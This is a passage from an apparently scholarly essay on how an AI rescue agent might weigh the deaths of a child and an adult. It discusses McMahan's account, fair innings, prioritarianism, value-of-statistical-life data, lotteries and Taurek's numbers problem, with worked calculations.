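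Those who think the worst age to die is later can appeal to two further considerations in McMahan's work. A life develops a story as it goes on, and an early death wastes the effort people have invested in their futures. Millum isn't convinced by either. If having a life story is good, a baby who dies without one is at least as badly off in that respect as an adult whose story is cut short. As for investment, he doubts that someone who put money into the stock market and lost it all is worse off, apart from the disappointment, than someone who never had any to invest. He concedes that some people have the intuition that the person who never had the chance to invest is worse off, but that wouldn't help McMahan.

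A designer who can't decide between the curves could average them. Suppose she thinks connection is complete either at 5, which gives the child a *c* of 1, or at 25, which gives him about 0.25. The average is above 0.45 if she gives the earlier age a probability of at least 27%. If she instead followed the theory she found most likely, the earlier age would need a probability of more than 50%. Plant and colleagues describe both methods without choosing between them. Averaging assumes that a fully counted year is worth the same on every theory, which is open to dispute. For the newborn, averaging favours the adult unless she gives the deprivation account a probability of about 40% or more.

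### Adults with weak connections to their future

If weak connection reduces what a baby loses by dying, it should do the same for an adult. Campbell notes that McMahan's account usually agrees with the deprivation account from young adulthood onwards, unless something such as dementia weakens the connections between the parts of a person's life. Suppose the adult in the two-victim case has dementia and a *c* of 0.5. Her 24 years then count as 12, and the agent goes to the child first even if his connection won't be complete until he is 25. It would also choose a healthy woman of 70 over this woman of 60 if their chances of survival were equal, even though both would live to 84, which gives the older woman only 14 more years.

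McMahan's defenders might accept that result for severe dementia, since a patient who can hardly remember yesterday may have less of a stake in next year. It is harder to accept for adults who simply live from day to day, with few long-term plans and little interest in their past. Millum proposes an anti-snobbery principle, under which death is not significantly worse for a busy intellectual than for an unemployed "couch potato". He suspects that philosophers, who spend years writing books, overrate long projects. McMahan's account could also give lower scores to adults with severe intellectual disabilities, and disabled people would object to it much as they do to QALYs.

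Millum avoids this problem by letting *c* reach its maximum at a modest level of mental development. A normally developing 5-year-old has memories and lasting interests, and knows that she has a past and a future. Anyone who thinks she still has less at stake than an adult must name something very important that she lacks and nearly all healthy adults have. This approach gives adults who live for the moment the full *c*, but it also removes most of the reason for giving the child in the two-victim case a low *c*. People with advanced dementia may still get a lower *c*, because they may have lost what a 5-year-old has.

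### Campbell's three medicines

Campbell argues that anyone who considers a young adult's death worse than a newborn's will make circular choices. In his example, Alex and Ben are newborns with a fatal disease, and a clinic can have only one of three medicines. All the years of life the medicines give would be in full health.

| Medicine | Alex | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| X | Dies as a newborn | Lives to 80 |
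| Y | Lives to 30 | Lives to 80 |
| Z | Lives to 70 | Dies as a newborn |

The clinic should choose Y over X, because Y gives Alex 30 good years without taking any from Ben. It should choose X over Z, because 80 years for one newborn is better than 70 for another. Under Y, Alex dies as a young man and misses 40 years, while under Z, Ben dies as a newborn and misses 80. Someone who would prevent a young adult's death even when the newborn has twice as much to lose must choose Z over Y. These three preferences form a cycle, so a clinic that held them would pay a little for each exchange and end up with the medicine it started with.

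The clinic could perhaps pick one medicine when all three are available and ignore the circle, but whichever it picks, it would have chosen differently if one of the others had been missing. McMahan has suggested a justification for picking Y. When only Y and Z are available, Alex reaches 30 either way, so his strong interest in living on will exist whatever the clinic does. When X is also available, that interest will exist only if the clinic chooses to let him grow up, and McMahan thinks there may be little reason to satisfy interests that exist only because of one's own choice.

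Campbell answers with a case in which we can create a person who will live for either 30 or 70 years. Her interest in living past 30 would exist only because somebody chose to create her, yet it would clearly be wrong to give her 30 years when she could have had 70. He concludes that the preference for young adults is the least plausible of the judgements that produce the circle. He considers this a strong reason to give it up, but does not call it decisive.

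The utilitarian decision rule can't rank outcomes in a circle, because it gives each outcome a single number. A designer who uses McMahan's account therefore has to give up one of the judgements, and an obvious way of programming the account gives up the wrong one. Suppose the agent scores each outcome by subtracting the badness of every death in it, compared with a life of 80 years, and connection is complete at 25. X scores −0.8, Z scores −10.8 and Y scores −50, so the agent lets Alex die at birth to spare him a worse death at 30. McMahan rejects this conclusion. He thinks that dying at 30 is worse for Alex than dying at birth, but that Alex is better off with the 30 years.

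### When to measure the connection

The circle arises because McMahan measures Alex's connection at the age when he would die, not at the age when the clinic treats him. If the agent used each baby's connection at the moment of choice, Alex and Ben would have the same low *c*. The medicines would then rank by total years, with Y first, X second and Z last, and the circle would disappear.

This creates a different problem, which Campbell credits to the philosopher John Broome. Suppose a hospital knows that it will receive one dose of a drug in 25 years. Without it, a boy born today and a woman who is now 30 will both die then. The dose would give him 50 more years or her 25. Today the boy has hardly any connection to the man who would enjoy those years, so the agent promises the dose to the woman. When the drug arrives, he is 25 and fully connected to his future, so the agent gives it to him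 instead, breaking its promise even though everything happened as it had predicted.

Injuries before birth raise a similar problem. Plant and colleagues describe a pregnant woman who could take a drug that would treat her illness but cause serious birth defects, as thalidomide did. The foetus has almost no present interest in its adult life, so an agent that considers only present interests would treat the injury as trivial. One reader of their report objected that McMahan also counts future interests. The injured child will grow up to have strong interests that the drug has damaged, whereas a foetus that dies never develops them.

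Plant replied that this only raises the question of which future interests count, which Hilary Greaves has pressed. If only interests that will actually exist count, then saving a baby is good for it if the agent saves it, but letting it die isn't bad for it if the agent lets it die. The agent would need to know what it was going to do before it could work out what it ought to do. Whether the agent measures connection at the time of action or at the time of death makes no difference in the two-victim case, because both deaths would happen now, but it matters for an agent that also plans vaccinations or stocks medicines.

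### Bednets or therapy

The account of death can also decide whether it is better to save lives or to improve them. Plant and colleagues work at the Happier Lives Institute, which ranks charities by the wellbeing they produce. In 2022 they compared the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bednets, with StrongMinds, which offers group therapy for depression, and GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households. Their main assumptions were:

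- Bednets prevent one death for every $3,000.
- The average victim of malaria dies at 20 and would otherwise have lived to 70, with a life satisfaction of 4.95 out of 10.
- 58% of victims are under five, with an average age of 1.5. The average age of the others is 46.
- By preventing grief and raising later incomes, bednets provide about another 6.7 WELLBYs per $1,000.
- Therapy provides 77 WELLBYs per $1,000 and cash provides 8.

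On the deprivation account, if the neutral point (where a further year is neither good nor bad) is 0, preventing a death is worth 50 × 4.95, or about 247 WELLBYs. Bednets then provide about 90 WELLBYs per $1,000, 1.16 times as much as therapy. If the neutral point is 5, the years saved are worth slightly less than nothing, and the only remaining benefits of bednets are higher income and less grief. Therapy is then more than ten times as cost-effective as bednets, and even cash is more cost-effective than bednets. On the Epicurean view, the neutral point makes little difference to the result.

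Under McMahan's account, Plant and colleagues found that therapy came out ahead on every version they tried, by between 1.1 and 12.5 times. Their stated assumptions seem to imply a gap of at least 1.7. If connection is complete at 5, a child who dies at 1.5 has a *c* of a third, so the 68.5 years she loses count as about 23. The average loss over all malaria deaths falls from 50 years to about 23, with these results in WELLBYs per $1,000:

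| Neutral point | Bednets, deprivation account | Bednets, connection complete at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89 | 45 |
| 1 | 73 | 37 |
| 2 | 56 | 30 |
| 3 | 39 | 22 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 |

So at the 2022 estimate for therapy, bednets do better only if one accepts the deprivation account and puts the neutral point below about 0.7. But the Happier Lives Institute's *Changelog* shows large revisions to the StrongMinds estimate, from 26 in 2021 to 77 in 2022, then 62, 30, 47 and finally 40 in November 2024. At 40, bednets do better on the deprivation account for any neutral point up to about 2.9, but on McMahan's account only if the neutral point is below about 0.7. The small surveys that Plant and colleagues cite place the neutral point between roughly 0.6 and 2.5, and over nearly all of that range the ranking now depends on how bad it is for a small child to die.

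The estimate of 40 is uncertain. The Happier Lives Institute's *The wellbeing cost-effectiveness of StrongMinds and Friendship Bench* (2024) rates the evidence for StrongMinds as low to moderate in quality. The only randomised trial of its programme found very small effects, and relying on that trial alone would put therapy at about 7. Bednets would then beat therapy on either account of death unless the neutral point was very close to 5. The institute gives the trial only 20% weight because it tested a pilot for adolescents, the leaders were inexperienced, and 44% of the participants never attended a session. The bednet figures may also change, since McGuire (2026), in *HLI's Research Agenda for 2026 and 2025 Recap*, plans to update them and re-examine how much bednets improve the lives of people who would have survived anyway.

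## Extra weight for the person who has lived less

The measures so far that send the agent to the child do so because he has more to gain. Many people would give as a second reason that he has had less, since he has lived 6 years and the adult has lived 60. This difference doesn't affect a utilitarian agent's choice, because past years add the same amount to the total under every option.

To separate the two reasons, suppose the child in the two-victim case has an illness that will kill him at 30. If rescued, he would live 24 more years, just as the adult would, and suppose all these years would be equally good. Going to the adult first yields (0.9 + 0.1) × 24 = 24.0 expected years, and going to the child first yields (0.2 + 0.6) × 24 = 19.2. Each would gain equally from being rescued, but the adult is easier to save, so the utilitarian agent goes to the adult first. Anyone who would still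 go to the child first must think it matters in itself that he has lived only 6 years.

### Fair innings

*Fair innings?* (Adler, Ferranna and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea of a fair innings in public health to Harris's book *The Value of Life* (1985). Harris sets a fair innings at about 70 years and considers life beyond that a bonus, which society may withdraw if necessary to help others reach that age.

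Alan Williams, who had opposed Harris over QALYs, later explored the same idea in *Intergenerational Equity* (1997). He describes a feeling that everyone is entitled to a normal span of health, such as "three score years and ten", that anyone who gets less has been cheated, and that anyone who gets more is living on borrowed time. On this view, whether someone has been cheated depends on how long and healthy their life turns out to be, not on how much care or money they received, so a boy who dies at 6 has been cheated even if he had the best treatment in the world.

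Harris's threshold creates an abrupt change in what people can claim. A woman of 69 who would live one more year has a full claim to be saved, while a woman of 71 who would live another twenty has only a claim to a bonus. Williams suggested a more gradual social welfare function (a formula for ranking outcomes), which gives extra weight to people with a low quality-adjusted life expectancy. It would favour the child, and it would also give extra weight to someone who has been seriously ill for 60 years, because she has had less healthy life than her age suggests.

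A defender of fair innings can accept an old person's objection that her remaining years are as valuable to her as anyone else's are to them. In a thought experiment by Greg Bognar, one dose of a drug would give ten healthy years to either a patient of 20 or a patient of 70. The benefit is the same, but Bognar argues for choosing the younger patient because it would be unfair to give more life to the person who has already lived 50 years longer.

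It is harder to say how much priority the young should have. The philosopher Hugh Lazenby argues that people who die young are among the worst off over a whole life. He therefore applies to them Rawls's difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst off. Davies, in *Ageing and terminal illness*, objects that little can be done for some of these people. A bedridden girl with a few weeks to live may gain almost nothing from more money or opportunities. If nobody else's life could be improved unless hers was too, much ordinary medical spending would be unjust, although stopping it would not help her. This is a reason not to give people who die young absolute priority, but a designer could still give them extra weight while letting large benefits to others outweigh small benefits to them.

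### The complete lives system

In 2009 the bioethicists Govind Persad, Alan Wertheimer and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed the "complete lives system" for allocating scarce organs and vaccines. It combines five principles: favour the young, favour people who would live longer with treatment, save the most lives, choose between similar patients by lottery and, in a public health emergency, favour people whose work will save others.

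The system gives the highest priority to people between about 15 and 40, and less to small children and older adults. Persad and his colleagues argued that adolescents have received years of education and care that an early death would waste, while babies have not. Millum's doubts about McMahan's appeal to investment apply here too, since a baby who never receives an education seems no better off than an adolescent who receives one and dies. Persad and his colleagues answered the charge of ageism by pointing out that everyone who is now 65 was once 25.

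In *Complete Lives in the Balance* (2010), Kerstein and Bognar objected that the system is open to the charge of discriminating unfairly against children, and that it has no method for balancing its principles when they conflict. The second objection is especially serious for an AI agent. In the variant with the sick child, both victims fall outside the favoured ages and would live equally long, but the principle of saving the most lives favours the adult, who has better odds. The agent cannot tell whether the child's youth outweighs those odds unless somebody gives it numerical weights for the principles.

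### Always sparing the younger person

*Driven towards a moral crash* (Lorente, 2020) proposes a much simpler rule for driverless cars: a car that has to choose whom to hit should spare the younger person. Lorente is answering the philosopher Patrick Lin, who imagines a car that will kill both an eight-year-old girl and an 80-year-old woman unless it swerves into one of them. Lin thinks choosing by age is as wrong as choosing by race or sex.

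Lorente replies that age is different because it changes for everyone at the same rate. A newborn is always the youngest person in an accident, so the car always spares her. As she grows older, she is less likely to be the youngest, so her protection declines. Everyone goes through the same decline, so Lorente argues that the rule treats people equally over their whole lives, which he calls age-relative equality. He does not rely on the girl having more years ahead of her or being more innocent. He also favours using as little personal information as possible, and thinks that age reveals less than a detailed profile would.

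The philosopher Norman Daniels defended age-based health care in a similar way. Since people normally pass through every age, he treated the division of resources between young and old as one person's plan for her own life. He argued that a prudent planner who did not know her age would rather improve her chance of reaching old age than extend her life once she was old. Davies, following Lazenby, objects that this works only if everyone lives equally long, because people who die young never receive the care given to the old.

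Lorente's rule has a related weakness, because it gives equal protection only to people who live under it from birth. A woman who is already 80 when the cars arrive did not have its protection when she was 8. The rule would also make a car favor a 15-year-old over a 17-year-old as firmly as an 8-year-old over an 80-year-old. Lorente acknowledges this difficulty and notes that any refinement would require more intrusive information. Taken literally, his rule would send the agent to the child in the two-victim case, however small the child's chance of survival.

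### The priority view

The priority view, or prioritarianism, replaces the fixed threshold and the strict age order with a sliding scale. Derek Parfit pioneered it, and on this view a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. The formula for the value of an outcome is

W = Σᵢ g(wᵢ)

where wᵢ is person *i*'s welfare over their whole life and *g* is a concave function, meaning that it rises with welfare but more and more slowly. An extra unit of welfare therefore adds more to the total if it goes to someone who has little.

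Let *g* be the square root and measure lifetime welfare in years lived. In the variant, the sick child reaches 30 if he survives and dies at 6 if he does not, so his survival is worth √30 − √6 = 3.03. The adult's survival is worth √84 − √60 = 1.42. The child's survival is worth about 2.1 times as much, which is above the tipping ratio of 1.4, so the prioritarian agent goes to him first. This choice lowers the expected total by 4.8 years. In the original two-victim case, the square root raises the ratio from 3.1 to 4.6.

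A common family of functions, named after the economist Anthony Atkinson, is g(w) = w^(1−γ) / (1−γ), where γ sets the strength of the priority. The formula gives a plain sum when γ is 0 and has the same effect as the square root when γ is 0.5. The logarithm replaces the formula when γ is 1.

| γ | Value of the sick child's survival relative to the adult's | Years the child must gain to go first |
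|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 33.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 13.7 |
| 1 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 28 | 0.25 |

The agent chooses the sick child once γ exceeds about 0.23, which is still a weak priority. With a γ of 2, it would choose a child with four months to live over an adult with 24 years left. As γ rises further, the rule approaches leximin, which Leben adopted for his cars. Davies's objection to absolute priority then becomes relevant again.

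A gradual scale handles small age differences better than Lorente's rule does. With the square root, ten more years for a 15-year-old count for only about 5% more than ten more years for a 17-year-old, so slightly better odds of success would be enough for the agent to help the 17-year-old instead.

The formula uses lifetime welfare, so it does not always favour the young. Suppose the adult has been so ill or unhappy that her 60 years contained only as much welfare as 6 good ones. If her next 24 years would be good, she and the sick child have had the same amount of welfare and would gain the same amount, so the agent goes to the adult, who is easier to save. But the agent would need to know how each victim's life had gone, which it would be very unlikely to learn during a fire. Using age instead is practical, but it disadvantages older people who have had hard lives.

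### What happens with American data

Adler, Ferranna and their co-authors worked out how the priority view would value safety for different people. They calculated each person's social value of risk reduction, which is how much social welfare rises per unit of reduction in that person's current risk of death. The utilitarian version equals the welfare the person would gain by surviving, while the prioritarian versions also depend on how much welfare the person has had or can expect.

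They compared these figures with the value of a statistical life (VSL), the standard measure in cost-benefit analysis. The VSL is the rate at which a person would exchange money for a small reduction in the risk of dying. A man who would pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death has a VSL of $10 million.

The researchers used the American survival curve and Census Bureau figures on income by age. They constructed lifetime incomes for people at five points in the income distribution, from the 10th percentile to the 90th, and adjusted death rates by income because richer people live longer. They assumed that people stay at the same percentile for life and spend their income as they receive it. A year's welfare was the logarithm of that year's income, with no discounting. For the prioritarian calculations, they used γ = 1 and γ = 2.

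- The utilitarian value of reducing a person's risk falls with age and rises with income.
- The prioritarian values also fall with age. With γ = 1 they are almost the same at every income, and with γ = 2 they are higher for the poor.
- VSL falls with age after 40, but for some income groups it rises before then. It is usually more than 20 times as high at the 90th percentile of income as at the 10th. For all the utilitarian and prioritarian values, that ratio is between 0.5 and 3.

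Adler, in *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy*, gives numbers from an earlier simulation in which each person's income stays constant for life. These are the values for its youngest and oldest groups at the two ends of the income scale, with the poor 60-year-old set to 1 in each column:

| Person | Utilitarian | Prioritarian, γ = 2 | VSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 20, low income | 2.8 | 9.1 | 2.8 |
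| Aged 20, top income | 5.7 | 5.4 | 44.6 |
| Aged 60, low income | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Aged 60, top income | 2.3 | 0.7 | 18.4 |

An agent that weighted people by their own VSL would value the rich 60-year-old's survival at more than six times the poor 20-year-old's. Rich people have a high VSL mainly because a dollar matters less to them, so they will pay more for the same safety, but that is no reason to rescue them first. American agencies avoid this result by using one average VSL for everybody, which values all survivals equally, as the survival measure does.

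Adler and colleagues also proved a result about pairs of people with the same income and the same risk of death at each age. If saving the younger person produces at least as much welfare as saving the older one, both standard forms of the priority view rank saving the younger person higher. They also always give the younger person's survival a higher value, relative to the older person's, than utilitarianism does. VSL has neither property. The result holds for any concave *g*, so it does not depend on the American data.

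The numerical findings are less robust. Adler and colleagues observe that moderate priority, with γ at 1, matches the common view that rescuers should favour the young and ignore income. But the match depends on assuming that only income makes one year better than another, and on using a logarithm to convert income into welfare. A designer who adopted γ = 1 because it ignores income would also have to accept its other consequences, such as the agent rescuing a child with four years to live before an adult with 24 when both have the same constant income.

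### Prospects or final outcomes

When the results of an act are uncertain, a designer can have the agent apply *g* either after or before averaging over the possible outcomes. In what economists call the ex ante approach, which is based on people's prospects, the agent applies *g* to each person's expected lifetime welfare and adds up the results. In the ex post approach, it applies *g* to each person's welfare in every possible outcome and then averages. The order makes no difference for a plain utilitarian sum.

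Adler illustrates the conflict with two people, Lillian and Maya. Under one policy, a coin toss decides which of them gets a lifetime welfare of 70 and which gets 30. Under the other, both get slightly less than 50 for certain, say 49. With the square root as *g*, the totals are:

| Policy | Judged by outcomes | Judged by prospects |
|---|---|---|
| 70 for one and 30 for the other | 13.84 | 14.14 |
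| 49 for each | 14.00 | 14.00 |

An agent that judges outcomes chooses 49 for each, although both women have a higher expected welfare with the coin toss. An agent that judges prospects chooses the coin toss, although it knows in advance that it will rank either result below 49 for each. Every form of the priority view has one of these two problems. So does any other rule under which moving welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one is always an improvement if the transfer narrows the gap between them and leaves nobody else worse off. The utilitarian sum avoids both problems, which some people see as a powerful argument for it.

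Adler prefers to judge outcomes. If one policy is certain to turn out better than another, he thinks it must be the better policy. Both women expect more from the coin toss, but he gives this less weight because one of them would reject the toss if she knew how the coin would land. A defender of prospects can reply that neither woman knows this, and that the coin gives them an equal chance, which is also what makes lotteries attractive.

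In the variant with the sick child, both methods send the agent to him. They can disagree, however, if the designer also adopts the survival measure and scores each person as 1 or 0. An agent that judges outcomes then gives a person with survival chance *p* a value of

p × g(1) + (1 − p) × g(0)

This rises linearly with *p*, so the agent maximises the expected number of survivors and the priority view has no effect. An agent that judges prospects adds up g(p) instead, which favours the person in greater danger. In the two-victim case, an agent using the square root still goes to the adult, because the total is 1.26 for the adult and 1.22 for the child. With a fourth root, which gives stronger priority, it goes to the child, with a total of 1.55 against 1.54.

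Luc Bovens and Marc Fleurbaey examined cases of this kind in *Evaluating Life or Death Prospects* (2012), starting with two people whose risks are independent. They found that when the only outcomes are life and death, there are more ways to satisfy concerns about prospects and concerns about outcomes at the same time. A short calculation helps to explain why. Let the survival of both people be worth 1, the survival of neither 0, and the survival of only one *m*. If their chances are *p* and *q*, the expected value is

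m(p + q) + (1 − 2m)pq

When *m* is a half, only the expected number of survivors matters. When *m* is less than a half, the agent prefers the two people to have the same fate, and the term *pq* adds value. For a given sum of chances, *pq* is largest when *p* and *q* are equal, so preferring equal outcomes also leads the agent to equalise their chances. When *m* is more than a half, the agent puts extra weight on not losing both people, so it does better to concentrate its help on one of them. In the two-victim case, with independent risks, the agent would go to the child first only if *m* were below about 0.12.

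Fleurbaey has proposed a third approach for the priority view. For each outcome, the agent finds the level of welfare that, if everyone had it, would be just as good as that outcome, and then averages these levels. If everyone is equally well off in each outcome, this approach agrees with people's own prospects. But the agent needs to know how people's fates are linked, and even the welfare of people its choice does not affect. For a rescue robot, judging outcomes person by person is much easier.

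### Whether the agent is still utilitarian

An agent with a concave *g* is not utilitarian in the ordinary sense, because it can choose an act that produces less total welfare, as it does in the variant. But like a utilitarian agent, it judges acts only by their consequences for people's welfare, and it can use the same predictions and welfare measure.

If the agent judges outcomes, its behaviour alone will not show which theory it follows, and the same was true of the designer who doubled the child's years. An agent that adds up √w may be taking w as welfare and giving priority to the worse off, or it may be a utilitarian that measures welfare as √w.

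Utilitarians can use this point to argue that the priority view double-counts. They already give more weight to a dollar for a poor person, because it does that person more good. Similarly, if the years from 6 to 30 add more to a life than the years from 60 to 84, the welfare measure should include that difference. People drawn to the priority view may be thinking of money or years, which usually matter less the more one has, and then applying the same reduction again to welfare itself. Adler confirms that the priority view reduces the weight of a rich person's income loss twice, once because a dollar adds less to her welfare and once because she is better off, but he regards these as separate reasons.

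A designer can easily make this mistake with years of life. The formula for the limited value of a life, with its ceiling of 100, already makes later years count for less when the designer applies it to whole lives. In the variant, the sick child's survival counts for 1.7 times as much as the adult's, so a utilitarian agent using this measure goes to the child. If the designer also takes the square root, the ratio rises to 3.3. The higher ratio would be justified only if the adult's 60 years reduced her claim both because further years would do her less good and, separately, because she had already had more than the child.

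Prioritarians reply that the variant stipulates equal gains. Anyone who accepts this and still wants to help the child cannot be counting a difference in benefit. The survey by Cooper and colleagues gives this reply some support, since most participants were more averse to inequality than to personal risk. A utilitarian may answer that people find it hard to imagine equal gains, because they associate a young man's next 24 years with falling in love, starting work and having children. If those experiences make his years better, the gains are not equal, and a utilitarian can count the difference without giving him extra weight.

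## Claims of unequal strength and the use of lotteries

The priority view puts extra weight on the child's years but still adds everything into one total. Many people think a rescuer also owes something to each victim separately. Philosophers call this a claim, meaning a reason to help a person that the helper owes to that person.

People can benefit from something without having a claim to it. In *Treating Broome Fairly*, Piller imagines needing an onion for his dinner. A neighbour he has helped may owe him one, but hardly anyone else does, although anybody's onion would do him as much good. In a sum of welfare, a larger gain to one person makes up for another's loss. But a person whose claim goes unmet can still complain of unfairness, even if the agent had good reason to help somebody else.

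### Broome's theory of fairness

John Broome holds that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. Suppose two patients have equal claims to a single dose of a drug. The only way to satisfy their claims equally is to give the drug to neither. Broome accepts that this would be perfectly fair, because he thinks fairness is only about how one person's treatment compares with another's. But he thinks a doctor should still treat one of the patients, because the benefit outweighs the unfairness.

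A lottery is a compromise. Only one patient gets the drug, but both have the same chance of getting it, which is fairer than handing it to one of them. If their claims are unequal, Broome would give the person with the stronger claim a better chance, but still give the other some chance. When two people are equally hungry and there is food for one, each should have a 50% chance. If one of them is very slightly less hungry, it seems implausible that his fair chance falls to zero.

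Other philosophers object that leaving everyone with nothing can't be perfectly fair. Wintein and Heilmann (2024), in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, propose that fairness requires satisfying people's claims as far as possible, as well as in proportion, and that the first requirement takes priority. Under both their theory and Broome's, a rescue agent should rescue someone, but for Broome the reason comes from outside fairness.

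### What the two victims have a claim to

Piller points out that whether the young have stronger claims than the old depends on what the claims are to. If sick people have a claim to medical attention, their age makes no difference, but if they have a claim to a reasonably long life, the young have the stronger claim. A designer who uses claims therefore still has to decide what matters to the victims.

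In the two-victim case, if each person has a claim to survival, the claims are equal and a fair coin seems appropriate. If each has a claim to their remaining years, the claims are 74 years for the child and 24 for the other victim, so a proportional lottery gives the child a 74/98 chance, or about 76%, of getting help first. If *q* is the chance that the agent goes to the child first, the expected number of years is 29.0 + 20.2*q*, and the expected number of survivors is 1.0 − 0.2*q*.

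| Policy | Chance of going to the child first | Adult's chance of survival | Child's chance of survival | Expected survivors | Expected years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always adult first | 0% | 90% | 10% | 1.00 | 29.0 |
| Fair coin | 50% | 55% | 35% | 0.90 | 39.1 |
| Equal chances of survival | 67% | 43% | 43% | 0.87 | 42.5 |
| Lottery weighted 24 to 74 | 76% | 37% | 48% | 0.85 | 44.3 |
| Always child first | 100% | 20% | 60% | 0.80 | 49.2 |

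The weighted lottery saves about 5 fewer expected years than always going to the child first, and the coin flip saves about 10 fewer. The coin flip also saves about ten fewer lives in every 100 such emergencies than always going to the adult first.

The 76% depends on treating years as the strength of a claim. Wintein and Heilmann distinguish a claim's strength from its amount. In their example, Romeo owes Abram 20 and Benvolio 60 but has only 40 left. The two claims are equally strong though the amounts differ, so it is fair to pay half of each debt. If the victims' years are also amounts, the child's claim to 74 years is larger than the adult's claim to 24 but no stronger. Only the survivor gets any years, and gets all of them, so treating the claims equally would mean giving both people the same chance, as with a coin toss. A designer who wants to use the weighted lottery has to argue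 that having more years at stake gives the agent a stronger reason to help, which Chappell would accept but Harris would not.

It also matters whether the lottery distributes chances of being helped first or chances of survival. A fair coin gives both victims the same chance of being helped first, but not the same chance of survival. To equalise their chances of survival, the agent would have to go to the child first two times in three. If chances of survival should instead be proportional to the years at stake, the child's chance should be about 3.1 times the adult's. Always going to the child first gives the child a 60% chance of survival and the adult 20%, a ratio of 3. So a designer who accepts the proportion of 24 to 74 could use it to justify either a lottery or no lottery.

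### When one claim is much stronger

Brad Hooker, a critic of Broome, imagines a medicine that could save either one person's life or another person's little finger. If the life is a thousand times as important, a proportional lottery gives the second person about a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the medicine. Hooker thinks it would be completely fair to save the life without holding a lottery.

Piller agrees about this case but denies that Broome's theory recommends the lottery. A lottery is a fairer procedure, but it risks a very unfair result if the weaker claim wins. When one claim is much stronger, that risk outweighs the gain, and the agent should satisfy the stronger claim. When the claims are nearly equal, the lottery is fairer overall. Broome offers no formula for weighing the fairness of a lottery against its disadvantages, so a programmer would have to decide whether 24 to 74 is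 close enough to justify a lottery.

Kirkpatrick and Eastwood raise a more basic difficulty, that it is almost impossible to calculate the right weights for a lottery. The measures in earlier sections give different weights. The square-root version of the priority view values the child's survival at 4.6 times the adult's, which would give the child an 82% chance of going first. On McMahan's account, with connection complete at 15, the child loses 30.3 fully counted years and the adult 24, so the child's chance would be 56%. An agent that maximises can ignore many such disagreements because every ratio above 1.4 leads to the same act, but in a proportional lottery every change in the ratio changes the odds. An agent that holds lotteries is also harder to check, because an auditor would need to see many rescues to tell a weighted lottery from a fixed preference. The same difficulty arises with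 language models that choose at random ("The weights implied by what people and language models choose").

### Diamond's objection

Under the utilitarian decision rule, the value of a lottery is the average of the values of the acts it might select, weighted by each act's chance of being selected. A lottery is therefore never better than the best of those acts. If two acts are equally good, every lottery between them is as good as either.

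John Harsanyi derived utilitarianism from a few axioms, including one that requires social choices to follow expected utility theory. The economist Peter Diamond objected to that axiom in 1967. Suppose two patients need the same dose equally and would benefit equally. The axiom implies that tossing a coin for it is no better than giving it to the first patient outright. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it was fair to both.

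A designer can build Diamond's view into an agent by having it apply the priority view to people's prospects. With the survival measure and a square root, the two acts score 1.26 (adult first) and 1.22 (child first), as before. A lottery that gives the child a 42% chance of going first scores 1.34, so the agent prefers it to either act. But if the lottery picks the adult and the agent then reconsiders, it faces the same choice, and a new lottery again scores 1.34 against 1.26 for going to her. It would keep drawing lots while both victims waited. To prevent this, the designer has to make the agent stick to the first draw, so its choice must depend on what has already happened as well as what will happen next.

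Broome can explain Diamond's judgement differently, by treating unfairness as part of what makes an outcome bad. A child who dies after losing a fair draw has suffered less unfairness than a child who never had a chance, so the two outcomes differ in value even though the same person dies in both. An agent could include unfairness in its total, but someone would have to assign it a number. For an agent that counts years, the coin would be worthwhile only if the extra fairness was worth more than 10 years of life.

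Utilitarians usually reply that a lottery has value only through its effects. It may prevent favouritism and bribery, and people who lose may feel less resentment. It is also a harmless way to break an exact tie. But a robot that draws a random number outside a burning house produces few of these benefits unless the public knows about the policy, and people who know that the policy leads to more deaths may trust the robot less. Broome (1984), in *Selecting people randomly*, considers the utilitarian approach to such choices inadequate. Supporters of lotteries can still judge acts by their outcomes, however. Peterson, in *The moral importance of selecting people randomly*, defends a lottery for pandemic flu vaccine on purely consequentialist grounds, while criticising governments for overemphasising utilitarian considerations such as a person's ability to contribute to society.

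### Whether the numbers count

If each person's claim is separate, two claims may not outweigh one. Suppose an agent can save either Al or both Bob and Cait. John Taurek argued in 1977 that it may do either. He saw no greater loss on the side with more people, because each death is a terrible loss to the person who dies, but nobody suffers two deaths. He thought that always saving the larger group was no more compatible with equal concern than saving people in order of IQ or social importance.

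Taurek's view is less permissive than it sounds. *Each Counts for One* (Muñoz, 2024) explains that Taurek thinks the agent must save someone if it can do so with little sacrifice, and must not save Bob alone when it could also save Cait. He does not require a coin toss, though many readers think he does. He says he would toss one if his only motive were equal concern for each person.

Derek Parfit replied that we save the larger number because we give equal weight to saving each person. Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon developed this into an argument about ties. Suppose the agent must choose between saving Al and saving Bob, and nothing favours either. Now suppose that saving Bob would also save Cait. If the agent still decides exactly as it would have without her, it seems not to have counted her at all.

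Muñoz thinks equality can't settle the matter for either side. He compares the two views to voting rules. Under majority rule, swapping two voters' names never changes the result, so no voter has special influence. The same is true of a unanimity rule, which gives every voter a veto and resembles Taurek's view. Majority rule also has positive responsiveness, meaning that one changed vote breaks a tie. Kamm and Scanlon's argument relies on this property, but a two-thirds majority rule lacks it and still seems to treat voters as equals.

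A utilitarian therefore needs some reason other than equality to count the numbers. Broome (1998) offers one in *Kamm on fairness*. He thinks that only a coin toss is fair when the choice is between saving five people and saving one, but that the agent should save the five anyway because the greater good overrides fairness. This won't persuade Taurek, who denies that there is a greater good, but it shows that someone can take his concern for fairness seriously without giving the five only an even chance of being saved.

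The two-victim case has one person on each side, but the survival measure still adds the adult's chance to the child's. Someone who shared Taurek's outlook and wanted to show equal concern would presumably give both people the highest equal chance of living, using a lottery that sends the agent to the child two times in three. In 100 such emergencies, this lottery would save about 13 fewer people than always going to the adult.

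### Small claims against a large one

Many people who would save five lives over one still refuse to let a large number of trivial benefits outweigh a life. Parfit himself didn't think that one must cure two people's headaches rather than save one person from death. A utilitarian agrees about two headaches but thinks that enough headaches would outweigh a death. If a headache lowers the quality of one day by a tenth, then preventing about 270,000 of them is worth as much as saving a child who would live another 74 healthy years. A utilitarian agent would let the child die to prevent any more headaches than that.

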